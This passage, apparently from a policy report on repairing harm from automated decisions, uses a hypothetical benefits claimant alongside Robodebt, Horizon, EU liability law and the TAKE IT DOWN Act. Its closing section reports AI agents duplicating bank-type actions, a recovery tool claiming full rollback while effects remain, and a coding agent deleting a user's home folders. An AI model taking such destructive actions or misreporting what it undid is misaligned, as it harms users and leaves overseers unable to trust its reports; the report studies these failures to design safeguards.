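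Banks do not always comply. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found some banks taking longer than 10 business days and giving the credit late or not at all. The procedure also starts only when a customer complains, so errors the bank finds itself do not trigger it.

Bank of America stopped investigating many fraud reports in September 2020 and ran them through an automated filter instead, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. The bank was paying unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards for 12 states during the pandemic and faced a surge of fraud reports, some of them false. If a report matched any of three indicators, the bank rejected it and usually froze the card, which also blocked new benefits. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that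 identifying fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable."

The bank relied on the filter alone to reject reports from more than 100,000 cardholders. Some went months without their benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. In California, the bank told people with frozen cards to verify their identity with the state's unemployment department, which had resolved only 1% of its incoming calls that August. The bank also applied the filter to old cases and took back more than 11,000 refunds it had already made permanent.

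The bank accepted the order without admitting the findings. The order bars it from rejecting a report or freezing a benefit card because of a filter alone. It also required the bank to find everyone it had wrongly refused, including former customers, refund them, and add a lump sum for the harm the freeze had caused. People who had lost more could take their evidence to an independent administrator, and the bank could not make anyone give up legal rights in return for payment. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* estimated the redress at hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of the fines.

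Regulation E would not help Reed, because it covers errors in payments, not an agency's decision that someone isn't entitled to them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1970, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. Six years later it declined to extend that rule to disability benefits, partly because they do not depend on financial need.

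The benefits agency could copy the banks' timetable. Suppose its appeals take 45 days, and it has to resume payments if it hasn't decided an appeal within 10 business days. Each household that appeals then gets about a month of interim payments. Of the 150 households that appeal each month, the 50 that are not entitled to the money receive about $50,000, and the agency never recovers $20,000 of it. The other 100 go two weeks without income instead of more than six. If that prevents even a quarter of the $2,000 of harm from each wrongful suspension, it prevents $50,000 of harm. The agency can avoid the $20,000 loss entirely by deciding appeals within two weeks.

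Claimants who aren't sure of winning might refuse interim payments for fear of having to repay them, so the agency should collect any repayment in small instalments.

### Reversal and other people's records

Reversal should put Reed where she would have been without the mistake. The agency has to restart her payments, pay the arrears, cancel any penalty and delete the fraud marker from her file. It should do this for everyone it knows to be in her position, without waiting for each of them to appeal. (Undoing what an AI agent has done in other people's systems is harder, and belongs to the section on speed.)

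Other organisations may still hold wrong records after a decision is reversed. The agency may have told a housing office that it suspected Reed of fraud, and the payroll company will keep supplying the wrong match until somebody corrects it. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An agency can do this only if it logged who received the data.

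The Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people it linked to possible fraud. Many had done nothing wrong, and people could be denied a payment plan for a debt because they were on the list. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million over the list.

A second organisation may also have made serious decisions. In Britain, the faulty accounting system Horizon led the Post Office to accuse subpostmasters, who ran its branches, of stealing. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once in 2024, but the law excluded prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the benefits ministry. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the DWP had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Reviews of those cases were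 still under way in late July 2026. Some of the convictions may well be sound, but nobody can know which until the cases have been reviewed.

### Who should pay

Arrears repay Reed what the agency owed, but they don't cover the late fees. The law has three main ways to decide who pays for losses like these.

| System | What the injured person must prove | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
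| Fault | Harm, carelessness, and that one caused the other | Whoever was careless | Outsiders can rarely see who was careless |
| Strict liability | Harm, a defect, and that one caused the other | The manufacturer, however careful it was | It may cover only certain kinds of harm |
| No-fault fund | Harm of a kind that the fund covers | Everyone who pays into the fund | Careless and careful organisations may pay the same |

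Requiring proof of fault works badly when several organisations contributed to the error. Reed would have to find out whether the payroll company supplied bad data, the developer wrote a poor matching rule or the agency failed to test it. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that American law often leaves people harmed by AI uncompensated, because developers limit their liability by contract and can blame whoever was supervising the system. In Reed's case, that would be a caseworker who had a few minutes to approve the flag.

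A no-fault fund avoids these arguments. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries this way since 1974, and in return injured people mostly can't sue. The United States has had a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on manufacturers of 75 cents on most doses. Both schemes cover injuries to health, so a fund for wrongful AI decisions would have to define which losses it covers, though a month of lost benefits is easier to value than a serious injury.

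Such a fund could also encourage accuracy if each deployer's contributions rose with its error rate. If 15% of the benefits agency's flags were wrong and each error caused $2,000 of harm, the agency would have to contribute $300 per flag. If it halved its error rate, the contribution would fall to $150. The fund would need to measure errors through its own audits, because an agency that reported its own error rate could understate it to contribute less.

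### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends strict liability for defective products to software. It applies to products first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive covers anyone who suffers harm, including people who never used the product, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless car can claim compensation. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability through a contract term or pay less because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm.

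Only three kinds of damage count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless it was used exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person did not use for work

Someone with one of these harms can also recover the financial losses that follow from it, such as wages missed in hospital, but lost income alone is not enough. If Reed lived in the EU, the directive would not compensate her for her suspended benefits or her late fees. She might have a claim if the suspension had caused diagnosed depression, but she would still need to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a test poorly suited to a program that checks payrolls.

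The rules on evidence are much better than the list of harms. Once a claimant has presented enough to make a claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form people can understand, so handing over millions of lines of raw logs may not be enough.

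The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use

If a product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. For very complex products, the court must presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it despite disclosure. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

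If a delivery robot knocked a man over and the company refused to release its sensor logs, the court would presume that the robot was defective unless the company proved otherwise. The company would therefore have the same reason to produce its evidence as the benefits agency has under the default rule. The presumption about safety rules may be less useful at first, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which claimants would most like to rely on, do not apply yet.

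Manufacturers can still argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for certain products. They can normally also argue that the defect arose after the sale, unless it came from software or updates under their control. People have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and claims usually expire ten years after the product reached the market. Free and open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

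A second law would have helped people whose losses the directive leaves out. For claims based on fault, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have eased the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation in some cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of someone who suffered discrimination by a recruitment system. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it expected no agreement.

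Rejected job applicants, refused borrowers and suspended claimants therefore have to rely on national law, anti-discrimination rules or the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. The GDPR looks most promising for someone like Reed, because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. But with so little money at stake, she would probably need to join a group claim to afford to sue.

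### Three look-backs

When one fault harms thousands of people, relying on individual claims is a poor way to find them. Three governments have had to repair harm on this scale. None of the systems involved relied entirely on modern machine learning, and two used no machine learning. These cases still provide the best evidence on repair, because compensating 40,000 people is no easier when the error came from a neural network.

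Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to spread a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while they were claiming benefits. Unless they could explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

Dutch officials demanded that parents repay all their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. From 2013 they selected some of the parents to investigate using a risk model trained on past cases, which counted not being Dutch as a sign of risk. But a harsh legal rule and the officials who applied it caused most of the harm.

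Horizon was ordinary accounting software with bugs that made money seem to be missing from branches.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 recognised parents | More than 13,300 paid so far |
| Time until the harm stopped | Over 4 years (2015–2019) | About 14 years (2005–2019) | About 16 years, until prosecutions ended (1999–2015) |
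| Money | A$751 million wrongly collected, A$112 million paid in 2022, A$475 million more approved in 2026 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, or over €1.2 billion | £1,666 million by July 2026 |
| Still waiting in 2026 | About 125,000 registered claimants, when the court approved the money | Parents claiming losses above €30,000 | More than 2,300 claimants in the largest scheme |

Robodebt took so long to repair partly because the government had not disclosed what it knew. The government refunded most of the money in late 2020 and paid compensation similar to interest in 2022, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a much more serious allegation, that officials had known the scheme was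 unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Two claimants tried to reopen the settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to a new one in 2025.

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved the settlement in June. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without evidence, and those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Others can ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. A new category covers people who became mentally ill after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to be complete by March 2027, but individual payments will only start in mid-2028.

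The settlement covers only people who registered for it, so it is not a full look-back. The Federal Court of Australia warned in its *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) that anyone who missed the deadline of 6 March 2026 would get nothing, although it later let in people who registered by mid-May. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. That is fewer than a third of the 433,000 people the government had pursued, and it knew who all of them were. Any compensation left over goes back to the government, so it has little reason to search for those who didn't register.

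Compensation can count as income and reduce the recipient's benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* describes the government's legal changes to prevent this.

Robodebt also cost the government more than it was meant to save. It was expected to provide most of the A$1.7 billion in savings projected over five years from a package of welfare measures. Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts its cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

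### What made repair faster

The Post Office, by contrast, has accepted late claims. Its main scheme, for people who had covered false shortfalls with their own money, received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021, and another 12,192 people have come forward since then, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). A strict deadline in 2021 would have shut out 83% of the claimants known today. Many of the late claimants probably did not trust the organisation that had accused them to treat them fairly, or did not know that the software had been at fault.

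For years the Post Office paid compensation slowly. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, blames an adversarial claims process and holds the Post Office responsible as well as its lawyers. In 2019, 555 subpostmasters settled their lawsuit for about £58 million, but roughly £46 million of that went to lawyers and the investors who had funded the case.

Fixed payments helped to speed up compensation. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 29 November 2024* (2025) shows that about 3,300 people had received £499 million. Twenty months later, the number of people paid had quadrupled, and more than 9,300 of them had taken fixed awards of about £75,000. People with quashed convictions could choose a fixed £600,000, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Has financial redress been delivered promptly?* found that almost everyone who accepted it had received the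 money within about a year of the scheme's launch. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026), about 87% of claims had been settled by October 2026, and the government had announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon.

The Dutch experience shows that fixed payments can still require case-by-case review. The government promised €30,000 to every parent harmed, and about 70,000 people applied, far more than it had expected. Many did not qualify, and officials had to reconstruct old files to find out who did. Parents with larger losses then joined a second queue for individual assessment, which in 2025 the government hoped to clear by around the end of 2027.

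A fixed payment is therefore quick only if eligibility is easy to check, and it pays some people too much and others too little. The Bank of America order deals with this better than Robodebt's settlement, which makes people choose between a fixed sum and an assessment. Under the order, everyone affected gets the lump sum and can still claim more, so a family that needs money this month does not have to give up a larger claim to get it.

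In the Horizon case, British taxpayers have paid most of the compensation, although Fujitsu built the software. According to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, a committee of MPs urged Fujitsu in June 2026 to make an interim payment immediately. It was right for taxpayers to pay first, because the subpostmasters could not wait for the government and Fujitsu to agree on their shares, but taxpayers should not have to wait for developers to pay their share either.

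### Orders to delete a model

Compensation does not prevent further errors. The most drastic way to remove a fault is to destroy the model, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has ordered several times.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' photos to train facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about its facial recognition feature and had kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. Deleting the models took away what the company had gained from the data, which deleting the photos alone would not have done. But Everalbum said it had already released a newer model that used none of the customers' photos, so the loss may have been small.

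The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the FTC banned the company for five years from using such systems for security. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models built from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. Neither measure compensated the people harmed.

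It is very hard to check that a company has obeyed an order like this. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury, which is a deterrent, but an inspector who finds an empty folder cannot rule out a copy on somebody's laptop. A company could also train a new model to imitate the old one before deleting it. Researchers can sometimes test whether a model was trained on a particular photo, but the tests are unreliable, especially when the company controls access to the model. Regulators could check compliance more easily if companies had to record, before anything went wrong, which data went into each model and which models were built from others.

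Deletion can also destroy evidence. Rite Aid's customers might need the model or its records years later to prove that the system had misidentified them. Perez found that no existing AI law fully sets out what an organisation must preserve when it stops a system. A sensible order would have the regulator or another independent body keep a sealed copy until the look-back was finished, unless the data were too sensitive for anyone to hold.

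Deleting the benefits agency's AI would be the wrong remedy in Reed's case, because a new model using the same payroll feed would probably flag her again.

### Reed's case from start to finish

Suppose the benefits agency has adopted the banks' timetable and repairs Reed's case properly. Suppose it has also agreed to pay households $25, on top of the arrears, for each day their benefits are wrongly suspended.

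| Day | Task | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | The agency stops Reed's payments |
| 5 | | She appeals |
| 19 | Interim relief | Ten business days have passed without a decision, so payments restart |
| 40 | Reversal | A reviewer phones the warehouse, cancels the suspension and pays about $630 for the 19 missing days |
| 41 | Correcting records | The agency tells the payroll company and the housing office, and asks both to confirm the correction in writing |
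| 45 | Compensation | It sends her $475 for the 19 days without waiting for a claim |
| 60 | Compensation | She shows that she lost $700 in late fees, loan interest and the cost of getting her car back, so it pays the other $225 |
| 90 | Removing the fault | The developer changes the software to require a matching date of birth as well as a name |

An outside tester should check the last change by running old cases through the new software. The software should no longer flag Reed or others like her, but it should still catch most of the people who hid a job, because fixing the first error could have created another.

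The agency can then begin its look-back by searching the past three years for suspensions in which the date of birth in the payroll entry did not match the claimant's. It finds 400. Caseworkers check them at $80 each, or $32,000 in total, and conclude that 320 of the households were eligible. Only 90 of these had appealed. The agency sends the other 230 their arrears and the daily payment, and follows the Bank of America order by trying for about a year to trace anyone who has moved.

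## Making veto and repair work at the speed of deployment

In the repaired version of her case, Dana Reed waited until day 40 for a reviewer's decision. That was fast enough only because interim relief had restarted her payments on day 19. In general, a right to object protects someone only if

notice + understanding + objection + response < time until the harm is irreversible

with both sides counted from the decision. Suppose Reed gets no interim relief. The letter takes four days to arrive, she needs six to make sense of it and collect her bank statements, sending them takes one, and the agency answers in 45. That is 56 days. If her landlord can end the lease after 30 days without rent, she wins her appeal 26 days too late.

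The agency could meet the condition by answering within 18 days, or by waiting 14 days before it suspends her and answering within 32. A clearer letter would also help by shortening Reed's six days. A household with savings might last three months, but the agency has to plan for households without savings, which might last three weeks, rather than for the average.

Frequent updates make the condition harder to meet. If the developer changes the model every two weeks, Reed's reviewer will be looking at a system several versions newer than the one that flagged her. The claimants' panel has a similar problem, since a yearly approval might cover 26 versions when the panel has seen test results for only one. Asking the panel to approve every update would be unworkable, so the agency could instead run each new version on 1,000 old cases and go back to the panel if more than, say, 2% of the results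 change.

When an AI handles a high volume of cases, a fault keeps harming people while the first victim is still waiting for an answer. At 150 a month, the AI wrongly flags about 280 households in the 56 days before Reed gets her answer. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that high volume also makes staff more likely to simply endorse the AI's output.

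Suppliers also add delays. The agency may have to ask the developer, which asks the payroll company, which asks the warehouse. If each takes 10 days to reply, 30 days pass before anyone considers Reed's evidence. The agency chose these suppliers, so its deadline should keep running while it waits for them.

### A 48-hour deadline in practice

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a deadline for removing intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. They must also explain clearly how to make a request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026).

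There is good evidence that a legal duty can speed up removal. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to act on, and half under X's own rules against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The study took place before the Act's deadline applied, so it shows why a law was needed but doesn't measure how well this one works.

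Less is known about what has happened since May. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that week that all the major platforms had set up a way to make requests, but that advocates could not see how the platforms were deciding them. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The campaign group NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* describes the first seizures of website domains under the Act. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to report a platform if it had not responded within 48 hours. None of these sources shows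 how often platforms meet the deadline, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks platforms to publish the figures.

Some sites may ignore the law. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that appeared to honour neither copyright claims nor TAKE IT DOWN requests and had no formal process for removing content.

The bigger weakness is that the 48 hours begin with the request, not the upload. Someone has to find the image first, and by then other people may have saved it. Qiwei Li, who led the X study, told Hindi that the law leaves survivors "searching for their own abusive content" and starting again when it reappears elsewhere. AI makes this worse, as Techdirt points out, because it can quickly produce many distinct images. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones.

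Fast removal also leads to mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that systems like this attract abusive requests to remove lawful material. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while leaving an unlawful one up may cost it $53,088, so a cautious platform will remove nearly everything it is asked to. Unlike copyright law, the Act has no counter-notice procedure for restoring lawful material. The deadline is still reasonable, because a platform can restore a lawful photo later but cannot make people forget an intimate one. It would be better if platforms also had to keep a hidden copy of what they remove and hear from the person who posted it.

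### Staged release

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and people had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small share of customers first, it would probably have noticed the crashes before most machines received it.

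The benefits agency could do this with each new version of its AI. For one week, the new version would handle a random 20% of households, and the old version would handle the rest. Caseworkers would check the new version's flags before anyone loses a payment. At 250 flags a week in total, they would have 50 to check, which costs $4,000.

Suppose the update raises the share of wrong flags from 15% to 35%. Without the trial, the agency would wrongly flag 50 more households a week for the eight weeks until the first appeals came back, or 400 households in all. At $2,000 each, that is $800,000 of harm. If the update instead lowers the share to 10%, the trial keeps 80% of households on the old version for another week, so the agency wrongly flags 10 households it could have spared, at a cost of $20,000. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if more than about 3% of updates are as bad as in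 the first case.

The random draw matters because a deployer that tries new versions on the region with the fewest complaints may be picking the people least able to object.

### Holding periods and provisional effects

A holding period postpones a severe decision while lesser ones go ahead. British banks may delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster is behind it, because money sent to a fraudster is very hard to recover. A delay can also hurt honest customers, such as a couple whose house purchase stalls, so the bank needs a specific suspicion and can't hold every transfer. For the same reasons, the agency's 14-day pause makes sense for suspensions but not for a letter asking a household to confirm its address.

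A deployer that cannot wait can often make the first effect mild. In 2021 Google disabled the account of a father in San Francisco after its software flagged photos of his toddler that he had taken for a doctor. The police concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator could not reach him because his email address and phone number both depended on the account. Google could have blocked new uploads and left his email working. Any decision that cuts off the channel someone would use to object will fail the timing condition.

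For Reed, a provisional effect could mean that the agency tells no other department about its suspicion until her time to appeal has run out. Then nobody would have to write to the housing office afterwards to correct a mistake. But the office may go on helping some households that did hide a job.

### Limits that halt a system automatically

Stock exchanges have the best-known automatic halts. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in US stocks stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. American regulators introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, and the current version stopped trading four times in March 2020. Because the thresholds are set in advance, nobody has to decide during a crash whether to stop trading, or take the blame for that decision.

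The thresholds for a halt need to be set carefully. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The gap was so small that when trading resumed after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and China suspended the rule that same week.

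Market-wide halts also miss a fault inside a single firm. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, they made it worse. A cap on Knight's own orders would have worked much better than the email warnings or the staff's attempted fix.

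The benefits agency could cap its AI's flags in the same way. Suppose the AI usually raises 250 flags a week and has to stop issuing suspensions when it reaches 300. If flags arrive independently, chance alone would trigger the cap less than once in ten years. The faulty data feed from the stop-line example, which adds 75 wrong flags a week, would have about a 92% chance of triggering it in the first week, even if no household knew it could call.

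The cap has two drawbacks. A real surge in fraud would also trigger it, and the agency would overpay some people while caseworkers investigated. The cap would also miss a fault that replaced 75 correct flags with 75 wrong ones, because the total would not change. The agency therefore also needs the phone line.

### Records that make a decision reconstructible

A reviewer can't tell what went wrong with a decision if nobody knows which system made it. For each decision, the agency should record the model version, the inputs and where they came from, the score, the cut-off and what the caseworker did. To go back to an earlier version, the agency needs more than a copy of the model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what else a deployer may need, including the old configuration, the versions of connected tools and the steps for converting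 stored data back. It recommends testing the whole rollback procedure beforehand, which Knight evidently had not done.

A deployer that rents its model may be unable to rerun it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Claude Fable 5 model from all users three days after release, because the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals and it could not sort users by nationality. Perez reports that the model returned worldwide on 1 July. For more than two weeks, no deployer could have used the model to rerun a disputed decision. Contracts can require a developer to keep old versions available for appeals, though the developer will charge for this and a government order would override the requirement.

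Storage would cost little, since 20 kilobytes a month for each of the agency's 50,000 households adds up to 12 gigabytes a year, less than many phones hold. The bigger problem is privacy, because the agency would be keeping details about tens of thousands of families who never had a dispute. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would cover most appeals, but not the agency's three-year look-back.

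### How many appeals reviewers can hear

Suppose the agency gets 400 appeals a month about all its decisions, and each reviewer completes 60.

| Reviewers | Appeals a month | Capacity | Load | Backlog added each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 400 | 420 | 95% | None |
| 8 | 400 | 480 | 83% | None |
| 8 | 800 | 480 | 167% | 320 |
| 14 | 800 | 840 | 95% | None |

An eighth reviewer is more useful than the first two rows might suggest, because the agency can then lose one reviewer and still keep up with appeals. If one of seven falls ill, the other six can complete only 360 appeals a month and fall behind by 40 each month. In an ordinary month the difference is small. Under standard queueing assumptions, an appeal waits about 1.3 days for one of seven reviewers to become free, compared with about five hours for one of eight.

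Neither team could cope with a bad update. If appeals double to 800 a month, eight reviewers fall behind by 320 cases a month. Three weeks after the update, the backlog reaches 224 cases and the wait for a review passes 14 days. After three months the backlog is 960 cases, or two months' work, so a household that appeals on the first day of its 14-day pause would lose its payments about six weeks before anyone read its file.

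Even after the agency withdraws the update and appeals fall back to 400 a month, eight reviewers can clear only 80 old cases a month, so the backlog from three months of a bad update would take a year to clear. Sixteen reviewers could clear it in about two months, if the agency could find and train eight more people.

Tying the AI's output to the reviewers' capacity would be better. The agency could stop automated suspensions whenever more than 200 appeals are waiting, which is 12 or 13 days' work for eight reviewers. To suspend more people, it would then have to hire more reviewers. It might be tempted to shorten the queue with six-minute reviews, so it would also have to keep running the hidden-file test.

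### Appeals written by AI

Appeals can double even without a bad update, because AI makes them easier to write. Free tools already draft letters for patients whose insurers refuse to pay, and a general chatbot can do much the same for a benefit claimant. This should mostly be welcome. Most of the eligible households in the look-back had never appealed, and some of them would probably have done so if writing the letter had taken five minutes. An AI can also explain a confusing notice, so Reed needs less time to understand it.

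The help may be poor, however. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer's. The FTC made the company pay $193,000 and, in 2025, finalised an order against such unsupported claims. A letter that cites invented cases could make an honest claimant look dishonest. The agency can reduce this risk by asking for facts and documents instead of legal argument, so that a claimant need only write, for example, "That job belongs to someone with another date of birth".

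Large numbers of automated submissions are a problem elsewhere. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended cash rewards for security reports in January 2026 because so many worthless AI-written ones were arriving. Anyone could send curl a report, but an appeal has to concern a decision about a particular person. If the agency accepts one open appeal per decision, 1,000 flags can produce at most 1,000 appeals about suspensions, however many letters people write with chatbots. Hearing them all would take 17 reviewers. At $80 a case, the nine extra reviewers would cost about $43,000 a month. Charging a fee would reduce the number of appeals at less cost to the agency, but it would mainly deter people who have just lost their income.

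Reviewers can also use AI, for example to group 300 appeals from people who all blame the same payroll feed, so that one investigation settles them together. But if an AI summary included the words "appears ineligible" about Reed, the reviewer would tend to defer to it, as reviewers did in the experiments on human review. It would be safer to let software grant appeals but never refuse them. If it could grant 300 of the 800 appeals by comparing dates of birth, nine reviewers could handle the remaining 500. Some people who lied would have their appeals granted, and the agency would have to check a sample to estimate how many.

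### Undoing what an AI agent has done

The benefits AI makes one kind of decision, which the agency can reverse in its own records, but an AI agent may take a dozen different actions in other people's systems within a minute. Suppose Reed's landlord uses an agent to manage the building, and it detects that her rent is late. The table sorts the agent's possible next actions into the five classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose in *Can You Undo It?* (2026).

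| The agent's action | Class | What repair can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reads Reed's tenancy file | No effect | Nothing to repair |
| Changes a private note in her file | Restorable | The agent puts back the saved version |
| Charges a $50 late fee | Compensable | A refund, plus any overdraft fee it caused |
| Cancels her key card | Hard to recover | A person has to let her in and issue a new one |
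| Emails her neighbours about the debt | Irreversible | A correction, an apology and perhaps money |

An action is restorable only if someone saved the earlier state, the agent has authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Many actions don't meet these conditions. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common connection standard. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only about half of the ratings matched, and most of the others were more pessimistic.

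Undoing an action can also harm someone new. In eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, another person edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. Merging the versions kept the later work in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the other four for a human to resolve.

Pairing each compensable action with one that offsets it is a promising approach. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every action an agent takes. If no car is available for a trip, the software retries and looks for alternatives. If these fail, it works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and the flight. On complex tasks, it was at least 1.5 to 8 times better, in both time and the amount of text processed, than methods that let a language model plan the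 recovery. But if the software cannot find an offsetting action, it proceeds as if there were nothing to undo. It could therefore report a complete rollback while the email about Reed's debt was still in 30 inboxes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a more honest design that shows the user, before a rollback begins, which effects will remain.

Agents also cause harm when they lose track of what they have done. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting the connection after a simulated service had carried out an agent's request but before the agent received confirmation. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When it lost the confirmation and tried again, it recovered in only 21% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and it duplicated an action in 66% of trials. A duplicated action could be a second bank transfer. When every receiving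 service recognised and ignored repeated requests, Gemini and another commercial model together recovered in 97% of cases. The experiment covered only 12 workflows and tested recovery from faults, not undoing on request. Still, the improvement is so large that banks and booking sites should not wait for better agents before blocking duplicates.

Results from real use are much less encouraging. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people relying on recovery features in 38 agent products. Recovery succeeded fully in 19 cases, succeeded partly in 54 and failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. These counts can't be read as failure rates, because most reports came from sites where people go to complain about bugs. Still, none of the 38 products offered a way to compensate for what an agent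 did in outside systems. Activity logs had the best record, with no outright failures in 25 reports, because they let people work out what happened and repair it themselves. Research has so far done little to address this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback.

Most products rely instead on asking the user before the agent acts. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent tasks, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 per task. People tire of such requests. Hapuarachchi describes a user of Google's Gemini command-line tool who chose "allow always" for a stuck installation. The agent then ran a command to delete the user's home folders.

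Another problem with approval is that the agent would ask Reed's landlord, not Reed. A short delay might protect her better. The "undo send" feature in an email program works by holding a message for a few seconds before sending it. If the landlord's agent held messages about tenants for a day and copied them to the tenant concerned, Reed could object before the email was sent. Urgent messages, such as gas leak warnings, would need an exception.

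### Finding the operator

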